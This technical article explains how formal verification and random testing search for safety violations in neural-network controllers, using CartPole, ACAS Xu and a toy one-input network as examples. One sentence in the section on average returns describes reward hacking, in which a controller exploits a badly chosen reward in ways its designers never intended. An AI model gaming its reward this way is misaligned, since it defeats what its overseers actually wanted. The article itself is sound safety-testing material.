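# Formal verification and random testing as complementary searches for safety violations in learned controllers

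## Learned controllers, safety properties and two ways to check them

A controller is a function that maps the observed state of a system to an action. For example, it might map an aircraft's position and speed to a turn command. Engineers used to write such functions by hand. A learned controller is produced by a training procedure, usually as a neural network, and people can't tell what it will do in a given state by reading its weights. To find out whether it can act unsafely, they mostly run it. Random testing draws states from a fixed distribution, runs the controller on them and checks the outcome. Formal verification uses a program, the verifier, that tries either to prove that the controller meets a safety requirement in every allowed state or to return a state in which it violates the requirement.

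Researchers are interested in using both methods because they have different weaknesses. Random testing can miss a small pocket of unsafe states however carefully the tester sets it up, while a verifier can run out of time or report a violation that can't happen.

### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

The usual source of learned controllers is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, describe it as a loop. At each time step the controller (the literature says "policy") receives a state and picks an action, and the environment answers with a new state and a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from that step on,

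r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the controller with the highest expected return.

Deep Q-learning is one way to do this. A network takes a state s as input and outputs one number q(s, a) for each action a, its estimate of the return that follows from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards. Whenever the system moves from s to a new state s′ and earns reward r, gradient descent adjusts the weights so as to shrink the squared gap

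[(r + γ·max q(s′, a′)) − q(s, a)]²

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The finished controller picks the action with the highest estimate.

Each of these updates uses a state that the system visited during training. The trained network also returns an action for every other state, and that action depends on the shape the fitted function happens to have there. This often works well, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that neural networks can react incorrectly to even slight changes in their inputs, which could be dangerous in a network that steers an aircraft.

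### Why a high return is no statement about every state

The expected return averages over starting states and any randomness during a run, so it can hide a few very bad cases. Suppose a task gives one point per step for 200 steps, and a controller crashes halfway through only when it starts in one particular state out of 10,000. If all starting states are equally likely, its average return is 199.99 out of 200, a difference too small to notice on a training curve. A success rate has the same problem because it is an average of ones and zeros.

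An experiment in *VESPA* (2026) shows that a high average return doesn't guarantee safety. It uses CartPole, a standard benchmark task in which the controller must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The experimenters trained 21 decision trees and 32 ensembles of trees, then selected three of each with a high return. All six had a near-maximal average return, but a verifier could not certify any of them as safe over 200 steps. For two of the six, the experimenters also found runs that reach an unsafe state before step 200. For the other four, the verdict might be a false alarm. These controllers are trees rather than neural networks, but the point about averages doesn't depend on that.

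CartPole's reward matches the safety requirement exactly, because the controller earns reward at every step until it reaches an unsafe state. A badly chosen reward therefore can't explain any safety violations here. In practice, the reward is often also badly chosen, and the controller may then collect it in ways its designers never wanted, which is called reward hacking.

Researchers have tried to build safety into training. A common approach, which *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes, adds a cost for unsafe behaviour and maximises the return while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold. This surely helps, but because the constraint applies to an average, a controller can satisfy it while failing badly from a few starting states. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warned that standard evaluation is so inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic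 failures that it can create "a false sense of safety".

### Safety of one decision, safety of a whole run

Checking every state requires a precise definition of failure. A safety property on a single decision consists of a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The controller f violates the property if some x in X has f(x) in Y, and such an x is a counterexample. The property covers only the controller's output for a single input and does not model the aircraft or how its state changes over time.

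One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table of the best turn advisories by dynamic programming (a method that works backwards from the outcomes). The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. These controllers therefore learned from a table rather than by trial and error. Each network receives the distance and direction of an intruder aircraft, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories (strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

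Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. The one they call φ₃ has these allowed inputs:

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from that of the controlled aircraft by at least 3.10 radians, so it is coming almost head-on;
- the controlled aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

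Property φ₃ forbids the network from choosing "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing, so the network must advise a turn. The verifier proved that φ₃ holds for all 42 networks it checked.

The closing speed is at least 1,940 feet per second, so two aircraft 1,800 feet apart at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other in under 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second changes the heading by about 2 degrees. The network commands the turn, as φ₃ requires, but the turn makes almost no difference. Whether the aircraft survive depends on what the controller did many seconds earlier, which φ₃ does not cover.

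A closed-loop property concerns the controller and the system it steers, run together over many steps, so that each action helps determine the next input. Here the property consists of a set of starting states and a set of forbidden states, and it holds if no run from any starting state ever enters a forbidden one. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the two kinds of property "step-wise" and "multi-step".

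Bak and Tran (2022) wrote such a property for the same family of networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the range in which the system operates. A state is forbidden if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation left. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which favour the controller. They still found starting states that lead to collisions. In one case, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the controlled aircraft is flying slowly and the intruder hits it anyway. In some of the collisions, both aircraft stay at the same altitude. Only five of the 45 networks ever run under that condition, and all five are among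 the 42 that satisfy φ₃.

So a controller can pass checks on single decisions and still fail in the closed loop. The property checked may cover only a small part of the states that a run passes through. A correct action may come too late, or a later action may undo it. Small errors that are harmless individually can also add up, and Marzari and colleagues note that a controller can be robust at every time step and still violate safety over a long run.

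Conversely, a violation on a single decision may not endanger anybody, because the closed loop may never reach that input or the property may be stricter than safety requires. Katz and colleagues encountered the second case with their property φ₂, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst of the five scores when the intruder is distant and much slower. Their verifier returned counterexamples for 35 of 36 networks. These were real violations of the property as written, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, whatever it was.

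People still check single decisions mostly because it takes much less work than checking a sequence. As Landers and Doryab explain, verifying t decisions in a row is effectively like verifying one network t times as large, and the worst-case effort grows exponentially with network size. A closed-loop check also needs a model of the system that the controller steers, and its result is only as reliable as that model.

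### No failure in n tests, no failure for any allowed input

Suppose a tester draws n inputs x₁, …, xₙ from X, runs the controller on each and sees no forbidden output. The tester then knows that

f(x₁) ∉ Y, f(x₂) ∉ Y, …, f(xₙ) ∉ Y.

A verifier that succeeds establishes something else:

f(x) ∉ Y for every x in X.

The results of n tests establish only how the controller behaves on those n inputs. Extending them to other inputs requires a further assumption. One option is to assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the tests, which supports a statement about how often failures occur, but not that they never do. Another is to assume that the controller behaves similarly on nearby inputs, which is exactly what is in doubt with a neural network. More tests cover more inputs, but they still require an assumption about the rest. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included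 tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues observe that this is insufficient to prove that the networks contain no faulty behaviour.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a safety property holds for every input. It is equally conclusive whether it came from random testing or formal verification, and however long the search took, because anyone can confirm it by running the controller on that input.

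Falsification, a method between random testing and verification, searches for a counterexample by using earlier results or gradients to choose the next test. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that it needs fewer assumptions about the controller and the system than verification does, because the search need not be exhaustive. However, a failed search does not guarantee that the controller is safe, because the optimiser may have missed a violation.

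### Sound, complete and spurious

A verifier's "safe" verdict can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe controller safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "don't know" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always produces a proof or a real counterexample. Completeness doesn't guarantee an answer within a practical time limit. Katz and colleagues proved that their method is complete, but it timed out on one of the ten properties, which involved a single network and a large set of inputs.

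Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by over-approximating. They compute a set that is certain to contain everything the controller or the closed loop can do, but is larger and easier to handle than the exact set. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. A program that tracks only the range of each term, and not the fact that both are the same x, computes a range from −1 to 1, which is correct but far too wide.

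If the larger set contains nothing forbidden, the exact set can't either, so the proof stands. If the larger set does contain something forbidden, the matter is open. The violation may be real, or it may exist only in the surplus, in which case it is a spurious counterexample. (With x − x and a forbidden value of 0.5, the program would raise an alarm that no x can bring about.)

In the closed loop, the relevant set is the reachable set, which contains all states the system can enter from the given starting states. Over-approximation is a bigger problem there because the excess from each step carries into the next. Four of the six CartPole verdicts in *VESPA* remain ambiguous because the sets its verifier propagates can be larger than the true reachable sets. A suspected violation can also be spurious because the verifier analysed a slightly different system. Bak and Tran analyse a version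 of the collision-avoidance system that rounds each state before the network receives it. Their backward computation is exact for the rounded version, but a collision there may not happen in the original, so they replay it on the original system before counting it.

### A controller with one input

A very small controller makes these terms concrete. It was built for illustration; nobody trained it and no machine uses it. It has one input x between 0 and 1 and one output

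u(x) = 4000·[ReLU(x − 0.7) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.7005) + ReLU(x − 0.701)].

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. It is the standard building block of the networks above, and the formula is a neural network with three ReLUs. The safety property applies to a single decision. The allowed inputs are all x in [0, 1], and the forbidden outputs are all u above 1.

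All three terms are 0 up to x = 0.7, so the output u is also 0. The first term then becomes nonzero, and u rises with a slope of 4000 to reach 2 at x = 0.7005. At that point the middle term, which counts double, changes the slope to −4000, and u returns to 0 at x = 0.701. From there the three terms cancel, and u stays at 0 up to x = 1.

The output exceeds 1 exactly when x lies between 0.70025 and 0.70075. This interval is 0.0005 wide, so the violation rate (the share of allowed inputs on which the controller violates the property) is 0.05 percent. If each decision earned a reward of 1 when the output was at or below 1, and 0 otherwise, the controller would average 0.9995 over evenly spread inputs.

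At x = 0.7, the controller outputs 0, its lowest value, which gives no sign of a violation nearby. At x = 0.7005, it outputs 2, twice the limit. Testing the whole range in steps of 0.001 instead of at random would take 1,001 tests, including 0.7 and 0.701, and every output would be 0.

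## What a run of passed tests can and cannot show

Random testing does better on the one-input controller than the regular grid did, because a randomly drawn x has some chance of landing in the unsafe interval. A short calculation gives the number of draws needed to land there, and inverting it gives what a tester may conclude when no test fails.

### The chance that every test misses

Let p be the probability that a single test hits an unsafe input. If the tests come evenly from the allowed inputs, p is the violation rate. One test misses with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all n tests miss with probability

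(1 − p)ⁿ.

For the one-input controller, p is 0.0005, so the probability that 1,000 tests find no violation is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61.

To hit the unsafe region at least once with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

If each independent random test has probability p = 0.0005 of hitting an unsafe region, it takes about 5,990 tests to reduce the chance of missing the region to δ = 0.05. For this δ and small p, the number of tests is close to 3/p, so a region half as likely to be hit takes about twice as many tests.

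Adding inputs makes p shrink fast. Suppose a controller has five inputs, like the ACAS Xu networks, and is unsafe inside a box that spans 5 percent of the range of each. A uniform draw lands in the box with probability 0.05⁵, about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. Even 1.5 million tests all miss it with probability 0.63, and a 95 percent chance of a hit takes about 9.6 million. (The 0.63 doesn't carry over to the 1.5 million simulated encounters in the ACAS Xu certification work, because each encounter passes through many inputs.)

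### What n passes say about p

In practice the tester doesn't know p. But if p were large, n passes in a row would have been unlikely, and this limits how large p can reasonably be. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which n passes would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. After 1,000 passes, the bound is about 0.3 percent.

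The 95 percent describes the procedure. A tester who always reports 3/n as the upper bound on p after n passes will wrongly clear a controller with a higher p at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that this controller's p is below the bound, which would require an assumption about how common bad controllers are.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the version of the bound that allows for failures. With k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would still occur with probability at least 0.05. One failure in 1,000 tests raises the bound from 0.30 to 0.47 percent. It also shows that the controller is unsafe, so further tests measure how unsafe it is.

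A bound of 0.3 percent is compatible with a perfectly safe controller, with the one-input controller, and with one six times worse. No number of passes brings the bound to zero. Whether it is low enough depends on how often the controller will run. Over a million independent runs under the tested conditions, 0.3 percent allows 3,000 failures. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the accident rate of human drivers as on the order of 1.5 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need 200 million miles without an accident to show that a self-driving car does no worse, even if every mile counted as an independent test.

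The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so 1,000 passes limit p to 0.3 percent whether the controller has one input or fifty. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains controllers together with functions meant to certify them, relies on this to handle high-dimensional systems. But with more inputs, a region that fills 0.3 percent of the input space can span much more of each input's range. With one input, it is an interval covering 0.3 percent of the range. With five, it can be a box that spans 31 percent of every range, and with twelve, 62 percent. The paper calls its sampled guarantee weaker than a proof because it does not rule out a set of violating states.

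### The answer depends on where the tests come from

All of this holds for whatever distribution the tester draws from, but p depends on the distribution. For the one-input controller, drawing x uniformly from [0, 1] gives p = 0.05 percent. If x stays between 0.65 and 0.75 in actual use, drawing uniformly from that range gives p = 0.5 percent. If x never exceeds 0.6 in use, p is zero.

Tests sampled from the expected operating conditions estimate the failure rate in use, if the forecast of those conditions is right. Tests sampled uniformly from the state space measure the size of the unsafe region without a forecast, but most of them may cover states that never occur.

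A tester can also test the controller on states it visits in its own runs. These are realistic, but they depend partly on the controller's actions. A good pole balancer keeps the pole nearly upright, so states from its runs hardly test whether it can recover from a large tilt. After retraining or a hard push, it may visit quite different states, to which the old result does not apply.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) measured how much a controller's violation rate can depend on the region its runs start from. They drew starting states evenly within each of two regions and counted the runs that broke a limit on position, speed or angle. On a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, broke a limit in 8.58 percent of runs from the smaller region and 18.69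 percent from the larger one, which was 224 times the size. For a variant that adds a learned correction to a hand-designed controller, the rate rose from 14.60 to 40.65 percent.

They also trained controllers, enlarging the region step by step and only after sampling found no violation. Two quadrotor controllers that had passed on the initial region then both failed to complete a course in a more detailed simulator. This does not contradict the sampled guarantee, which covered one simulator and one set of starting states, because the flight took place outside both.

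### One rollout is one test

For a test of 1,000 rollouts with 200 steps each, n in the formula is 1,000, and the bound is 0.3 percent. Counting all 200,000 steps would lower the bound to 0.0015 percent, but this is a mistake because the steps are not independent. Each state follows from the one before it, and once the controller has settled the system, many steps may test almost the same input. If the controller and the system have no randomness, the starting state fixes the entire rollout, and the other 199 steps add no new draws.

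The safe way to count is to treat each rollout as one test, which fails if any of its steps violates the property. Then n is 1,000, and p is the probability that a 200-step run contains a violation, so the result doesn't cover anything after step 200.

Tests also lose their independence when their starting states have already been used to train or select the controller, because the controller will tend to do well on those states. To avoid this, *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) fixes the controller first and then draws new starting states independently of training and model selection.

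### Statistical guarantees for whole controllers

Statistical model checking automates this reasoning. A program draws independent scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and simulates the closed loop in each. If it stops without finding a failure, it issues a certificate that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of a violation is at most ε.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) applied such a procedure to 25 published controllers for simulated robots that walk, run or hop. With ε and δ both set to 1 percent, 459 consecutive passes would be enough by the formula above, though the paper's procedure requires well over 1,000. Nineteen of the 25 controllers failed, meaning that the robot entered an unsafe state, such as a fall, in at least one sampled run. Random testing is good at finding such failures, and it found these without a verifier. The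 certificate for the six that passed still allows up to 1 percent of runs to be unsafe.

The same program also trains controllers by adding each failing scenario to the training set, retraining and checking again until a check finds no failures. The paper claims that its humanoid robot "never falls regardless of its initial state", which is more than the certificate supports.

Repeated checking also raises the risk of accepting an unsafe candidate. A single check passes an unsafe candidate with probability up to 1 percent, but if retraining produced 20 unsafe candidates in a row, the probability that at least one passed would be up to 18 percent. Splitting δ across the rounds would fix this, but each round would need more tests.

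Conformal prediction, which Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, is a related method that uses scores instead of passes and failures. It gives each of K rollouts a score that is higher the worse the rollout went, sorts the scores in ascending order, and takes the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as a threshold. A new rollout from the same distribution will score no higher than this threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. With 999 rollouts and δ = 1 percent, the threshold is the 990th score, and if that score is in the safe range, a new run is safe with probability at least 99 percent. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses this method to certify a neural controller from sampled rollouts alone.

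The tester doesn't need to know the distribution of rollouts, but the new rollout must come from the same distribution as the tested ones. More exactly, their scores must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) argues that data from feedback-controlled systems often violate this condition. Giving each whole rollout a single score avoids the problem of dependence between steps, but it doesn't help when the conditions in use differ from those in the test.

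### Aiming the tests at rare failures

Plain sampling becomes expensive when p is small. To estimate p to within a relative error ε with confidence 1 − δ, Arief and colleagues derive that

n ≥ (1 − p) / (p·δ·ε²)

tests are enough. For the one-input controller, an error of 10 percent and 95 percent confidence, this gives about 4 million. The formula is generous, but they show that the growth with 1/p is real. Rare-event sampling tries to avoid it by drawing more tests where failures are likely and correcting for this afterwards.

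Importance sampling draws tests from a density q instead of the original density μ, and corrects for the change by giving a failure at x a weight of μ(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average over all tests then still equals the failure probability p in expectation. Suppose the tester suspects failures near x = 0.7 and draws half the tests from [0.69, 0.71] and half from the whole range. A test now hits the unsafe interval with probability 0.01275 instead of 0.0005, so 234 tests give a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, compared with 5,990 under plain sampling. Each hit has a weight of only 1/25.5, because the tester draws from that neighbourhood 25.5 times as often as plain sampling does.

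The gain depends on suspecting the right place. If the tester had picked [0.19, 0.21], half the tests would have been wasted, and the same chance would have required about 12,000 tests. Spreading the other half over the whole range limits this loss. Dietrich and colleagues call this split a defensive mixture. It keeps every weight from exceeding a fixed limit (here 2), and their guarantee for a finite number of tests depends on that limit.

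They find the suspicious region by fitting a statistical model to the outcomes of earlier tests and exploring where the model is unsure. They tried the method on a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller, where a reference run of 100 million samples put the failure probability at 0.0137. With a million samples, the method gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for plain sampling. The gain is small, but then failures in more than 1 percent of runs are not very rare. The model also missed some of the failure points, but the bound still held because of the defensive share.

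The more dangerous case is a second failure region that the tester doesn't suspect. Suppose the one-input controller had another unsafe interval of the same width near x = 0.2, so that p was 0.001. With half the tests aimed at [0.69, 0.71], a run of 1,000 would produce about 13 hits near 0.7 and, with probability 0.78, none near 0.2. In that case the estimate would be about 0.0005, half the true value, and the many failures near 0.7 would give the tester no reason to doubt it.

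Arief and colleagues warn that standard diagnostic checks can fail to reveal such an underestimate. They therefore learn a region that is certain to contain all failures and report an upper bound on p. This guarantee holds, roughly, only if pushing an input further in the dangerous direction never turns a failure back into a pass. The one-input controller does not meet this condition, since its output returns to 0 beyond x = 0.701.

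Multilevel splitting needs no suspicion about where to look, only a score s(x) that rises as the controller gets closer to a violation and reaches 0 when it violates the property. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. Their version works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs and compute the score of each.
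2. Set a level at the score that the best tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches 0.

Each round multiplies the estimate of p by about a tenth, so estimating a probability of one in a million takes about six rounds. If the property can't be violated, the level never reaches 0. The program then stops once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and reports a probability of zero.

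Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies whether two cars will collide. They used 500 properties, and formal verification had already shown that 172 of them have counterexamples and the other 328 do not. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed 8 of the 172, while splitting found a counterexample for every one, typically in 3 seconds rather than the 3 minutes plain sampling took. Both methods correctly reported zero for the other 328. Without the verifier's results, plain sampling's 8 wrong zeros would have been indistinguishable from the 328 correct ones.

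Splitting relies on the score to guide samples towards failures. Its theory assumes that scores vary continuously across the inputs, but on the one-input controller the natural score, u − 1, equals −1 on 99.9 percent of the range. Nearly all samples tie at that score, so selecting the best tenth leaves the level at −1 and splitting does no better than plain sampling. Splitting can also miss a separate failure region if scores rise gently over a wide area towards one region and abruptly towards another. The samples kept after the early rounds may then all lie near the first region, and small steps will not carry them to the second.

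Later work improves on both techniques. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines a method related to splitting with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several distinct ways. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) makes the sampling depend on the current state of a rollout, and reports more accurate estimates than plain sampling on four closed-loop systems. A tester can also follow the network's gradients towards a violation, though this doesn't estimate p. None of these methods can rule out a failure region that no sample came near.

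### The case for sampling

Despite these limits, sampling is still the only option for many controllers. The tester only needs to be able to run the controller, however large the network is and whether or not anyone can write equations for the simulator. Webb and colleagues estimated violation probabilities for an image classifier with about 2 million parameters in 5 to 15 minutes each. By comparison, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* puts the practical limit for closed-loop verification based on reachable sets at a few hundred neurons.

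Sampling can also estimate how often a controller violates a property, which a verifier's counterexample does not show. If one controller violates the property on a tenth of its inputs and another on one in 10 billion, a verifier can return a counterexample for both. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so people need to know whether the probability of a violation is below an acceptable level. This seems right for a controller that meets its inputs by chance, as long as the tests resemble those inputs and the acceptable level is high enough to check with a feasible number of tests.

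A tester can learn more from each rollout by recording how close it came to a violation. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, do this for a small racing car and an underwater vehicle. If the car's closest approach to the wall is one metre, the run gets a margin of 1. They then bound measures of the worst outcomes, such as the average margin over the worst few percent of runs. They also bound how much the risk can grow on a system that differs from the simulated one, based on how far the two systems' trajectories diverge. This second bound gives the tester some protection against an imperfect simulator, which a count of passed tests does not provide.

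The argument from acceptable risk fails when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker needs only one counterexample, however rarely it would come up by chance. Webb and colleagues concede that their method may be the wrong one in this case, since the counterexamples may occupy a region too small for it to detect, or even one that random sampling hits with probability zero.

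## How a verifier searches for a counterexample

A verifier doesn't depend on the chance of hitting a violation, because it works with whole sets of inputs instead of single ones. For a controller f with allowed inputs X and forbidden outputs Y, it answers one question:

is there an x in X with f(x) in Y?

The solver checks whether any input satisfies the conditions for a violation, so it returns "sat" when it finds a counterexample and "unsat" when it proves that none exists.

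### Interval bounds

The simplest way to handle a set of inputs is to carry a range for every quantity through the network. For a weighted sum, the upper end of the range uses the upper end of each quantity with a positive weight and the lower end of each quantity with a negative weight. The lower end does the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative end with 0. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

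Take the one-input controller with x anywhere in [0, 1]. The term x − 0.7 lies between −0.7 and 0.3, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.3. The middle one lies between 0 and 0.2995, and the last between 0 and 0.299. The middle ReLU has a negative weight, so the upper bound on the output is

4000·(0.3 − 2·0 + 0.299) = 2396.

The lower bound is −2396, while the true output stays between 0 and 2. The bounds are loose because they combine values that no single x produces. The first ReLU reaches 0.3 only at x = 1, and the middle one is 0 only for x up to 0.7005.

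A verifier can read such a range in three ways:

- If the range lies entirely outside Y, the controller is safe on these inputs.
- If it lies partly inside Y, the question is undecided.
- If it lies wholly inside Y, every one of these inputs violates the property.

The range from −2396 to 2396 contains both permitted and forbidden outputs, so it doesn't show whether the controller is safe. On the small interval [0.7003, 0.7005], the same method bounds the outputs between 1.2 and 2, all of which are forbidden, so every input in that interval is unsafe.

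For verifiers that compute output sets, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as an output set that lies wholly inside Y. This is much stricter than requiring a single bad input. The one-input controller could never meet this definition on [0, 1], because 99.95 percent of its inputs there are safe. Such a verifier must treat a partial overlap with Y as undecided and examine it further.

### Linear bounds

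Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by tracking how each quantity depends on the input. The verifier bounds each quantity with two linear functions of x instead of two numbers. One function is never below the quantity, and the other is never above it.

Sums of linear functions are again linear, so only the ReLUs cause difficulty. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is "unstable", and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

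α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1.

On [0.75, 1], all three ReLUs of the one-input controller are on, and the linear bounds are exact:

(x − 0.7) − 2·(x − 0.7005) + (x − 0.701) = 0.

Interval bounds on the same range allow outputs up to 2,000. To lower that bound to the limit of 1, a verifier would have to split the input range into pieces at most 0.000125 wide, or almost 2,400 pieces between 0.701 and 1.

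On the full range [0, 1], all three ReLUs are unstable. The upper lines for the first and last are 0.3x and 0.299x, and the lower line for the middle one is α·(x − 0.7005). Together they bound the output from above by

4000·[0.599x − 2α·(x − 0.7005)].

With α = 0, the bound's maximum is 2,396, no better than before. With α = 1, it rises to 5,604. With α = 0.2995, the terms in x cancel and the bound is about 1,678 everywhere. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so a program can safely adjust the slopes by gradient descent. But the lowest bound these lines can give is still about 1,678, far above the true maximum of 2.

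### Branch and bound

To get further, the verifier divides the problem into parts on which the bounds are tighter:

1. Compute output bounds for the current region, which at the start is all of X.
2. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, close the region.
3. Otherwise, run the controller on a promising input from the region. If it violates the property, return that input and stop.
4. If it doesn't, split the region in two and go back to step 1 with each part.
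5. When no open region is left, the property is proved.

A verifier can split the range of an input, or it can split on a ReLU by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear on what remains, and linear programming can find its exact maximum there. The ReLUs of the one-input controller switch at 0.7, 0.7005 and 0.701, which leaves four pieces:

| Inputs | ReLUs that are on | Output | Largest output |
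|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.7005 | first | 4000·(x − 0.7) | 2 |
| 0.7005 to 0.701 | first and middle | 4000·(0.701 − x) | 2 |
| 0.701 to 1 | all three | 0 | 0 |

On the piece from 0.7 to 0.7005, the output rises to its maximum at x = 0.7005. The verifier runs the controller there, gets 2, and returns the input as a counterexample. Random testing needed about 5,990 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. If the spike were equally high but a thousand times narrower, random testing would need about a thousand times as many draws. The verifier would still have four pieces to check, as long as the computer's arithmetic could resolve them.

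The same four pieces would prove the controller safe if the property forbade only outputs above 2, since none of them would contain a violation. A verifier that used interval bounds and kept halving the input range would never finish this proof, because halving never cuts exactly at 0.7005. One piece always extends a little beyond the peak, so its upper bound stays slightly above 2.

A controller with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. The three ReLUs here have eight, but only four can occur. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Branch and bound is practical only because good bounds close most branches early and many ReLUs never switch within a small region.

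### Exact solvers

Exact solvers start from the on/off choices themselves. Mixed-integer programming optimises a linear function while requiring some of the variables to be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU, it adds a variable d that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. The equation y = ReLU(z) then becomes four linear conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

The conditions force y to equal z when d = 1 and to be 0 when d = 0. If the solver temporarily lets d take any value from 0 to 1, they give the same upper line as the linear relaxation. Tighter values of l and u therefore help here too.

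Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a logical search over the on/off choices with a solver for the arithmetic. When some choices contradict each other, the solver can record the conflict and skip every combination that contains it. In the one-input controller, the first ReLU is off only if x is at most 0.7, and the middle one is on only if x exceeds 0.7005. These can't both hold, so recording the conflict removes two of the eight combinations. The same kind of conflict between the middle and last ReLUs removes two more, which leaves the four pieces in the table.

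Reluplex, the SMT solver that Katz and colleagues used to check ACAS Xu, searches with a linear solver for values that fit the whole network. It repairs ReLUs whose inputs and outputs don't match, and splits a ReLU into on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail.

### Current tools

Most current tools mix these methods. α,β-CROWN uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds for branch and bound. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for multipliers that incorporate the on/off decisions made so far into the bounds. For smaller networks, it can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. Marabou is an SMT solver developed from Reluplex. NeuralSAT also searches like an SMT solver, recording conflicts, but it uses bounds on the network to detect impossible branches.

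nnenum and NNV compute output sets in the form of star sets. A star set consists of a centre and several directions, with linear constraints on how far a point may lie along each direction. A network layer shifts and stretches the set, and an unstable ReLU either cuts it in two, which is exact, or forces the tool to enclose the result in a larger set. Both tools try coarse enclosures before they turn to exact cuts.

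The latest large comparison of such tools is an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on a main track of 3,373 problems. The previous year's report, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, lists eight teams. Marabou did not compete in 2026. The other four tools solved these numbers of problems:

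| Tool | Main method | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | star sets | 963 | 1,028 |
| nnenum | star sets | 695 | 683 |

These counts partly depend on how many benchmarks each tool entered, from 13 for nnenum to 24 for α,β-CROWN, which came first overall. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came a close second using a similar mix of bounds, exact solving, and branch and bound.

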